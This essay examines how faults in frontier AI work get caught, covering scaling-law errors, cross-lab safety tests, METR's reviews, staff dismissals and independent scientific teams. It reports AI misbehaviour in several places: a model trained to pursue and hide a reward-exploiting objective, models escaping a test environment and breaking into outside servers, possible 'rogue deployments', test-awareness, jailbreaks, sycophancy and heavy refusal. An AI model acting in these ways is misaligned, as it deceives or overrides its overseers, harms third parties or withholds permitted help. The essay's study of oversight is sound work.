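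Companies' safety policies show a similar emphasis. *Whose Safety?* (2026) observes that a narrow definition of AI safety, centred on frontier risks and models that act against their developers' intentions, has come to dominate these policies and determines which risks trigger action. Bengio and colleagues use a broader definition that also includes risks to society as a whole. A company may follow its policy fully without having to act on risks the policy leaves out.

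### Contracts and disputes over publication

Researchers at technology companies usually sign confidentiality agreements and need permission to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe four Meta employees who gave documents to the US Congress and alleged that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some kinds of data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. The best-known dispute in AI is over Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in 2020, after she refused to retract a paper on the problems of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

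More recent evidence is mostly second-hand. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic had hired three prominent economists since May to study AI's effect on jobs. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic, told her that former academics had sent him papers their new employers would not let them publish. He would not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check his account.

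Companies may also influence people they have not hired. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Tiku that most people on his former floor at MIT had some idea of working for Anthropic in the future. Researchers with that hope might avoid certain topics without anyone asking them to. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a policy manager at a non-profit warned that companies have a business reason to make their models look extremely robust. But *Studying People to Study AI* also emphasises the value of the companies' skilled researchers and their data on real use.

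### Which errors competition corrects

Companies have reasons to look for faults too. They may lose customers or face lawsuits when a product fails, and rivals can profit from exposing the failure. Some publish findings that hurt them. Anthropic has reported that criminals used Claude for recruitment fraud and malware, and it disclosed that its own safety tests had resulted in break-ins to other organisations' systems. Jack Clark, who leads its internal think tank, says its research improves public data even when the findings are negative.

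The threat of losses works best when harm appears quickly and people can trace it to one company. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice that their product damaged workers' lungs, but they concealed the damage for decades because they had no profitable remedy. If a chatbot makes people dependent on it, its developer may even earn more for a while.

A company has less reason to expose a rival's fault if it has the same fault. Suppose companies A and B have 100 customers each, and news of a serious fault drives away ten customers from every company that has it. If only A has the fault, B may gain those ten customers by publishing it. If both have it, B loses ten of its own by publishing.

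Competition should be good at correcting an overstated test score, because a rival can often repeat the test on the released model and the correction hurts only the company that exaggerated. Competition is much less useful if the test inflates every company's scores. It also gives companies little reason to challenge a definition of safety that leaves out risks none of them wants to pay to reduce.

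A company that has fixed a shared fault, or never had it, is an exception because it can advertise the difference. A developer with unusual methods therefore has a reason to expose problems that the others tolerate, provided customers care about the problem and can tell that the fix works.

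## What have rivals and outsiders caught that developers had missed?

Between 2020 and 2022, several companies trained their largest models inefficiently because they all followed the same rule, until a rival laboratory corrected it. People with much smaller budgets have since found other faults in developers' work, sometimes using only a published chart.

### OpenAI's rule for dividing computing power

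A developer with a fixed amount of computing power must choose between a larger model and more training text. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). A model a quarter of the size can therefore train on four times as much text with the same computing power.

In January 2020 a group based mainly at OpenAI proposed a rule for this choice. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights and measured how well they predicted text. They concluded that as computing power C increases, the best number of weights N and the best number of tokens D grow as

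N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27.

With 100 times as much computing power, a developer should make the model about 29 times as large but use only 3.5 times as much text.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 (175 billion weights) on 300 billion tokens. Other companies then built larger models without using more text. Jurassic-1 (178 billion weights) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) also used 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) used 270 billion.

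DeepMind had followed the same approach with Gopher, but its researchers later tested it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. They found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so 100 times as much computing power calls for a model ten times as large and ten times as much text. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computing power as Gopher had needed. Chinchilla beat Gopher, which was four times its size, on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, over seven points more than Gopher, and needed less computing power to run.

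Hoffmann and colleagues blamed OpenAI's error partly on the training schedule. Developers usually make large adjustments to a model's weights at first and smaller ones towards the end of training. OpenAI had planned all its runs for the same length and used scores from partway through to estimate how shorter runs would do. A run planned to be short would have scored better. Most of OpenAI's models were also very small.

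*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls this explanation incomplete and attributes much of the discrepancy to OpenAI's leaving the embedding out of its weight counts. The embedding is a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and it makes up most of a tiny model but little of a large one. With OpenAI's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model with four layers of width 128 has about 0.8 million weights without the embedding and 7.2 million with it. A model with 48 layers of width 1,600 has 1.47 billion without it and 1.55 billion with it. The second model is about 1,900 times as large as the first by OpenAI's count, but about 215 times as large by the full count. Among small models, the best size therefore seemed to grow faster than it really did.

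*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) came close to OpenAI's result by copying its schedule and its way of counting. This needed only models about the size of OpenAI's, so a group without DeepMind's budget might have diagnosed the error much earlier. But small models could not have shown directly that a model with 70 billion weights would beat one with 280 billion. In practice, the correction came from DeepMind, a second well-funded laboratory.

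### A fault in DeepMind's own calculation

DeepMind had estimated its rule in three ways. The third way was to fit a formula for the model's prediction error, or loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and text, and the other two terms shrink as the model or its training text grows. This method favoured smaller models than the other two methods. DeepMind's researchers attributed the difference to a slight curve in their data.

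Two years later Epoch AI found a different cause. DeepMind had not released the data, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered what they could from a chart in DeepMind's paper. Each dot on the chart was a model, and its position and colour showed the model's size, computing power and loss. The researchers read 245 dots from the image file, set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again.

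DeepMind's published values fitted the recovered data badly. They implied that a model the size of Chinchilla should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had used 20. The new fit gave about 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods. DeepMind had also reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs, though it had probably done fewer than 500.

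One of DeepMind's lead authors then confirmed what had gone wrong. Fitting software improves its estimates step by step and stops when the improvements become small. DeepMind's program averaged the errors across models instead of summing them, which made each improvement look tiny, so the search stopped too early. The paper also gave some values with too much rounding.

Epoch AI found the fault from DeepMind's published chart, with hardly any computing power and no help from DeepMind. If DeepMind had published only its conclusions, as many developers now do, outsiders could have seen that the three methods disagreed but could not have worked out which one was wrong. The correction also made DeepMind's main rule more credible, because all three methods now supported it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested the rule against several changes to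 the method and found that it still held.

### A method that many developers shared

Another of DeepMind's three methods became popular with other developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and DeepSeek. For each level of computing power, researchers train models of several sizes and plot their losses. The points form a valley, and the researchers fit a parabola to find the model size with the lowest loss. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that this can give the wrong answer even with perfect data. The real valley is usually lopsided, so the lowest point of a symmetrical parabola falls in a different place.

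Czech and colleagues, from a non-profit foundation and the University of Michigan, used data read from a chart in Meta's Llama 3 paper to estimate what this had cost the company. The parabola method recommended about 60% more text than fitting the formula directly would have. They estimated that Meta wasted 6.5% of the computing power for its largest Llama 3 model, worth about $1.4 million (90% confidence interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). Much of the error came from how Meta chose its test models, and careful screening of the data removed nearly all of it.

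This bias went largely unexamined for four years, while OpenAI's rule lasted about two. One likely reason is that a company that wastes 6.5% of a training run doesn't fall visibly behind its rivals, especially if they use the same method.

Outsiders can also introduce errors when they reuse a developer's data. A 2023 rule for training on repeated text relied partly on points copied from DeepMind's charts. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) refitted that part and found that the rule's advice reversed, from training smaller models for longer to training larger ones.

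At the rental price Czech and colleagues assume, a run as large as Chinchilla's would now cost less than $1 million, so a charity or university could pay for it. But Llama 3's largest model took 66 times as much computing power as Chinchilla, and demonstrating an error that appears only at the current frontier would still take a frontier developer's budget.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

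In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies switched off some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at protecting hidden instructions from users but easier than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety training. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. The two companies had apparently balanced caution and usefulness differently, and the comparison made the drawbacks of each choice easier to see.

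Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic was most concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because they might help people who wanted to misuse them. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the help included detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic also found that every model except o3 was to some degree sycophantic (too eager to agree with users).

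The results do not allow a fair ranking. Some of the prompts OpenAI reused to test Claude came from people who had spent time attacking OpenAI's own models, so they may have missed weaknesses in Claude. OpenAI's automated grader also made mistakes, and in one jailbreak test Claude was about as robust as o3 once OpenAI had accounted for these mistakes. Both companies tested only released models, so neither could have warned the other before a release.

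It is also unclear whether either company learned of a serious fault it had missed. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, and that its staff had found similar differences between its models. OpenAI has an obvious reason to say this, and outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI did credit Anthropic with testing situations outside its usual priorities, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior".

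Anthropic describes another comparison, in which participants in its fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab wrote over 300,000 scenarios where two principles conflict. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently. The researchers used the exercise to find contradictions and ambiguities in a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. They needed models from several developers, but no access to any developer's confidential information.

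### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It takes no payment for this work but accepts free access to models. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. No developer could have assessed all four companies this way, because none can inspect its rivals' unreleased models.

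METR did not need the four companies' approval to publish the report. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers cannot tell exactly what is missing.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low, but thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. Reviewing a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

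METR most sharply criticized Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. As its main evidence, Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The company wrote in its February 2026 risk report that none of them believed the model had reached the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at that statement. Five of the 16 had at first given an answer that implied more risk than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five for clarification and wrote that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong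 pressure on anyone. Even so, checking only the alarming answers can bias a survey, much as Meta's researchers could have biased their findings by demanding stronger evidence for bad news.

The survey would have been weak evidence even if everyone had answered clearly. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", so 16 people who thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as 16 who thought it was 1%.

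METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed that Anthropic had shown this. METR based its own view on its test results and the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. It expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey, and published a second version of its review on that assumption.

The review took no computing power, but it depended on Anthropic's cooperation. METR learned about the missing answer only from private correspondence. Anthropic also had the right to veto the whole review, though it asked for no redactions. Outside review is also not routine. A trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

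### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies respond to outside evaluations. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings:

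| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings with no specific and proportionate public response | 154 |

A response counted only if the company described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and publicly linked it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%, had such a response. Governments or other policy makers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

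Companies may have fixed some of the other 154 problems without saying so, or without crediting the evaluator. They may also have already known about some of these problems. The study is therefore better evidence of whether the public can verify repairs than of how many repairs companies make.

OpenAI has described one case in which outside criticism changed its work. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, it retrained them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a criminal could do with them. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it changed the retraining in response and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. Outsiders can thus sometimes correct an experiment they could not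 run themselves, if the company shows them its methods.

### Faults that insiders found first

Irregular had direct access to the faulty network, but Anthropic's staff found the three break-ins by searching the company's transcripts. The public also learned of the earlier escape at OpenAI from the company itself.

Companies often give outside evaluators limited access and information, and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Companies also do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that 68% of 519 evaluations cited in the documents that developers publish with new models were internal.

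Some outsiders also borrow the developers' tools. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, built on Petri, a testing tool released by Anthropic, to test whether models would sabotage their developer. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute made the simulated setting more realistic, so it did not simply repeat Anthropic's work. But a fault in the part of Petri it kept could mislead both organisations.

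### Why the known cases are a biased sample

| Error | Who found it | Access needed | Computing power needed | How long it stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule for model size | DeepMind | Published paper | Over 400 training runs and one very large model | About 2 years |
| DeepMind's faulty fit | Epoch AI | Published chart | Very little | About 2 years |
| Bias in the parabola method | Czech and colleagues | Published methods and charts | Little | About 4 years |
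| Anthropic's account of its survey | METR | Private correspondence | None | At least 2 months |
| Internet access at Irregular | Anthropic | Private transcripts and logs | Enough to search 141,006 test runs | About 3 months |

This list can include only errors that someone found and made public. Companies rarely announce mistakes they catch before a release, so the list probably understates what insiders catch. It may also understate what outsiders catch, because some of their findings are never published. Testers hired by OpenAI, for example, need the company's approval to publish.

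The last column is misleading as well. An error that everyone still makes has no end date, so it cannot appear in the table. The errors that last longest are the most likely to be missing, so the average for known cases will understate how long errors last.

Errors are also easier to notice when two results conflict. DeepMind's three methods disagreed, and so did the models that faced conflicting principles. But two evaluators can contradict each other only if both have run the same test on the same model, and the public record contains few such cases. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, and only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of them.

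Suppose that insiders find 40 faults in a system, outsiders find 30, and 20 of these are the same. Together they have found 50. If the two groups search independently, we can estimate how many faults there are in total. The outsiders found 20 of the insiders' 40 faults, which suggests that they find about half of everything. Their 30 faults would then be half of the total:

(40 × 30) / 20 = 60.

By this estimate, only ten faults remain. But suppose the system has 100 faults, and 40 of them lie in a blind spot that both groups share. Neither group would find any of those 40, so the estimate of the total would still be 60. Yet 50 faults would actually remain, five times the estimated ten.

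Researchers can measure missed errors more directly by planting known faults and counting how many testers find, as in blind auditing exercises within a company. This shows how well testers find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, but the planted faults won't include an assumption that nobody has questioned.

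## Can internal red teams and diverse teams replace many independent developers?

A company could try to supply the missing checks itself. It could employ an internal red team, whose members look for faults in their own organisation's system or reasoning, or it could build teams from people who approach problems differently. Whether either can replace rival developers depends on what the rivals provide. In the cases so far, they have provided four things:

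- finding faults in a given system, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models
- questioning the assumptions behind a system, such as the belief that Irregular's network was sealed
- trying a different approach, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla
- being free to report the result, even if it embarrasses the company concerned.

Internal red teams can find faults better than rivals can because they have more access. They are less reliable at questioning assumptions they share with their colleagues, and they can report only what their employer allows. Diverse teams are most useful for trying different approaches.

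### Finding a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic exercise that tested whether researchers could find a fault they knew nothing about. Marks and colleagues first trained a model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during post-training. One supposed bias was to score recipes higher if they contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases, and it began to exploit the others too. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and they also trained it not to reveal this objective.

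Four teams then looked for anything worrying about the model and tried to explain it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to trick the model into revealing the objective, and examined its internal workings. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

Rivals and academics usually have no more access to a closed model than the fourth team had, so an internal team has a large advantage in finding this kind of fault. But only one team worked with limited access, and it may have failed for other reasons. The exercise was also easier than a real search. The teams had reason to be suspicious because they knew it was an exercise, and the training data contained documents about the very biases the model exploited. If a model develops a bad objective by accident,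 its training data may contain no such documents.

A red team's instructions can also limit what it finds. OpenAI describes red teaming as detailed stress-testing of safeguards. A team at Irregular could do that job perfectly without asking whether the network was connected to the internet.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A company could ask some of its staff to argue against its assumptions. The Catholic Church similarly began appointing a "devil's advocate" in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether a critic playing a role has the same effect as one who means it.

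In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth recounts her first experiment. Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person, choosing from ranges that started at $1 to $75,000 and went up to more than $525,000. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The experimenters had secretly written all the messages that participants received. Two of the other three people always seemed to agree with the participant. The third seemed either to agree too, to argue sincerely for a high award, or to argue for one because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. The sincere critic and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

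Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere critic had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more arguments for the view they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere critic with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the first advocate believed what she was arguing and that the second believed the opposite, but they did not know what the third believed. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants suggested as many solutions as they could. Only the sincere critic led them to suggest more and better solutions. Asking someone to play devil's advocate removed the benefit, even when everyone knew that she agreed with her own arguments. Nemeth suggests that people engage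 less with someone who is playing a role because they cannot change her mind.

Nemeth has similar doubts about red teams, but her experiments apply to only part of what they do. A tester who gets past a safeguard can show colleagues the transcript, so it doesn't matter whether the tester sincerely expected to succeed. Sincerity matters more when a tester disputes a judgement, such as whether a test measures the right thing. Nemeth's tasks also had no known correct answer, so her experiments show how critics affect people's thinking but not whether critics help people find mistakes.

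Role-playing can still be useful in a group that already disagrees. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options, a task in which people tend to keep backing a losing choice. A devil's advocate reduced this tendency in groups whose members had started with different preferences. A formal procedure for expressing dissent may therefore help a company whose staff already disagree, but it is a poor substitute for real disagreement.

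A company could also invite a critic who already disagrees with it. The Catholic Church dropped the traditional post of devil's advocate in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it heard from the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud. His opposition was clearly sincere, although the Church decided that his argument was irrelevant.

### Does diversity beat ability?

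A diverse team may also find solutions that a team of similar experts would miss. The best-known argument for this is a theorem that the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published in 2004. It has several conditions:

- The problem is hard enough that nobody can reach the best solution from every starting point.
- Everyone can tell which of two solutions is better, and nobody replaces a solution with a worse one.
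- Whenever a solution falls short of the best, somebody in the population can improve it.
- Members of a group take turns to improve a solution until nobody can improve it further.

A large enough group chosen at random from a large enough pool of people will almost certainly do better than an equally large group of the best individuals.

Suppose there are four ways to test a model, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a company has two types of researcher, X and Y.

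| Starting point | Where X stops | Where Y stops | Where X and Y together stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.25 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

X is the better researcher, so a company that hires the two best applicants will hire two Xs. They will average 3.25, because the second gets stuck wherever the first did. If half of the applicants are of each type and the company picks two at random, it will get one X and one Y half of the time. Its average result will be

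0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 3.25 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.56.

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) use the theorem to argue that diverse teams of AI systems will make deeper discoveries than any single system. They add that diverse teams pursue rival ideas for longer, and that some members can be cautious while others speculate.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized Hong and Page's theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She found gaps in how it was stated and argued that what remained was trivial, because a large enough random group is bound to include everyone it needs to reach the best solution. The group of "best" individuals, drawn from a huge pool, consists of copies of one person, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. Hong and Page also ran simulations in which random groups did well, but Thompson attributed this to randomness rather than diversity.

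Extra assumptions can repair the gaps, for example that no two solutions are equally good. A result that is obvious once explained can also still help a manager who was about to hire two Xs. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Singer answered Thompson's point about the simulations, arguing that the variety of methods in the random groups does explain their success. But in the same year Patrick Grim, Singer and others showed that the random groups' advantage depends on the problem. It is greatest when the values of neighbouring solutions are nearly unrelated. When similar solutions have similar values, a skilled person can use what she learns from one to judge the next, and groups of experts can do better.

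The theorem assumes that everyone can tell which solution is better, which is its most doubtful condition when the goal is to catch errors. If X and Y both rely on a faulty score that ranks the third test above the fourth, Y won't move from the third to the fourth, and the mixed team gets stuck just as two Xs would. The theorem therefore supports trying several approaches, but it doesn't show that a diverse team will notice a mistake in its own measure of success.

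### Differences of background and differences of method

Diversity in Hong and Page's theorem means that people search for solutions in different ways. People from different countries, universities or disciplines may or may not do so. Women who entered primate research brought a new hypothesis, but students at two different universities made the same mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment. An AI company could recruit from 20 countries and then give everyone the same benchmarks and coding agent, which could lead them to search in similar ways.

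People with similar backgrounds can also use different methods, as DeepMind's researchers did when they estimated their rule for model size in three ways. Managers can require different methods and check that they are used, but they cannot plan around an assumption nobody has noticed. Different backgrounds may be most useful for catching such assumptions, because a newcomer may not share them. To get both benefits, a company would have to choose its methods deliberately and let newcomers challenge that choice.

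### NASA's safety offices

NASA had internal safety staff for decades and still lost two space shuttles. Foam damaged the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch, and Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames NASA's organisation and culture as much as the foam, and lists repeated failures to make the safety staff independent.

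| Year | What happened | What remained wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | After a fire killed three astronauts, Congress required separate safety offices | Their money was tied to the programmes they oversaw |
| 1986 | After the loss of the shuttle Challenger, a commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority | NASA created the office but did not give its head that authority |
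| 1990 | Government auditors criticised the way NASA funded its safety offices | NASA did not centralise the funding |
| 1999 | A review found that the safety organisation was not independent enough | The communication problems it described persisted until 2003 |
| 2002 | A task force proposed that safety staff hold one of three "keys" needed for a launch | NASA still had no independent safety office that could halt a mission |

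NASA told the Columbia accident board that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem, but the board found that this was untrue in practice. During Columbia's flight, a team of engineers studied the possible damage from the foam. The board thought the team had good leadership and the right expertise, but the team received vague instructions and had little direct contact with mission managers.

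The board recommended an independent technical authority. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." According to Spaceflight Now, only the authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly.

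An AI company could adopt the same arrangement by funding its red team through its board of directors and letting the team delay a release. If the head of product pays the red team and can overrule it, the company has the weakness that auditors found at NASA in 1990. Independent funding and the power to delay a release would make it harder for managers to ignore bad news, but they would not help if the team shared the managers' mistaken assumption. The Columbia investigation also cannot show that an independent authority would have saved the shuttle, since NASA had never tried one.

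Formal independence did not guarantee sound judgement either. In 1996, an advisory panel that Congress had set up outside the shuttle programme reviewed a major transfer of work to a contractor and found that the transfer had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, another review warned that cost-cutting was weakening the programme's ability to manage risk.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

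Suppose an internal team finds 80 of 100 faults in a system and a rival finds 30. The internal team is far more useful to the company's engineers. But if the company publishes only a quarter of its team's findings, the public will hear of 20 faults from the company and could hear of 30 from the rival.

A public dispute arose at OpenAI in 2026 over how freely employees can report what they know. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

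OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policy (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Forlini notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that OpenAI gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR.

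Korbak says OpenAI told him, but would not put in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a public post that Forlini quotes. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI was still developing its rules during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

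Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang says she was told she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. The letter also says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about how well OpenAI could monitor its latest models.

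The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, and the three researchers have an interest in defending themselves. A company needs some confidentiality rules, or it would be reluctant to let investigators in. But OpenAI wrote the rules, judged whether its employees had broken them and chose the penalty. Other employees who do not know what the three did wrong may avoid outside investigators to be safe. Staff at a rival developer would not risk their jobs by criticising OpenAI, though they would have known much less about the incident.

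The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. It had not done so by mid-November, when it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

OpenAI has had a similar dispute about its economic research. *WIRED* reported that at least two employees had left because the company had become more guarded about publishing negative findings, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that his team was becoming an "advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Windows Central reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, rejected the claims.

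A company can also reorganise the teams that check its work. In August 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks. Other groups took over the team's duties, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The work may therefore continue, but no single team is now responsible for it.

### Separate teams within one institution

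Scientists have sometimes built strong checks within a single project. The Event Horizon Telescope combines signals from observatories around the world into images of black holes. Because the observatories cover so little of the Earth's surface, many images can fit the same data, and researchers need assumptions to choose among them. Theory had led them to expect a bright ring, so they could easily have produced one by mistake.

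Galison, Doboszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration*, explain how the project guarded against this for its first image, of the black hole M87*. The project kept its four imaging groups apart and also varied the assumptions behind their images. Two of the groups used a long-established method and two used newer ones. When the groups compared their images after seven weeks, all four images showed a ring that was brighter in the south. The researchers then tried their methods on artificial data, including data from objects without a ring, to check that the methods did not create one.

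Galison and colleagues point out that the project may have left out real features, such as faint structures outside the ring, because it published only very secure results. Separating the groups also could not expose a fault in the telescope data they all used, although the project processed the data in more than one way.

Computer methods may also share approximations, which comparing the methods cannot reveal. Galison and colleagues give an example from cosmology, where simulations agree that dark matter is densely concentrated at the centres of galaxies, but observations suggest otherwise. Some researchers think the simulations agree because of the way computers carry out the calculations.

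The project released its data, so outsiders could also look for faults. Several groups recovered the ring. Makoto Miyoshi and two colleagues argued in 2022 that it was an artefact, but the project rejected their analysis.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has two large general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, at the same collider. They have different magnets, separate leadership and their own analysis software. In 2012 both found a new particle with a mass of about 125 GeV, which physicists identified as the Higgs boson. Because the two results agreed, each made the other much more convincing.

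Two detectors can also show the same false signal by chance. In December 2015 both ATLAS and CMS reported signs of a possible new particle at about 750 GeV, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it. By August 2016, the signal had disappeared as more data came in. Neither collaboration had announced a discovery, because by convention particle physicists wait until a random fluctuation would produce such a strong signal only about once in 3.5 million times. Having separate teams had not prevented the coincidence, but this strict standard, chosen before anyone saw the data, kept them from announcing it as a discovery.

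### Could an AI company do the same?

| Feature | In the scientific projects | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Teams stay apart until they have fixed their results | Four groups made images separately | Easy: two teams can assess the same unreleased model and submit their conclusions before they talk |
| Teams use different methods | The project chose several ways of constructing images | Possible, if managers will pay for a method they think is weaker |
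| Teams practise on cases with known answers | Researchers used artificial data | Possible, as Anthropic's planted objective showed |
| People fear a false claim more than a delay | A false discovery would have been a public embarrassment | Difficult, because a delay has an immediate cost and a missed fault may never come to light |
| Outsiders can examine the data | The telescope project released its data | Difficult, because companies protect their weights and transcripts |
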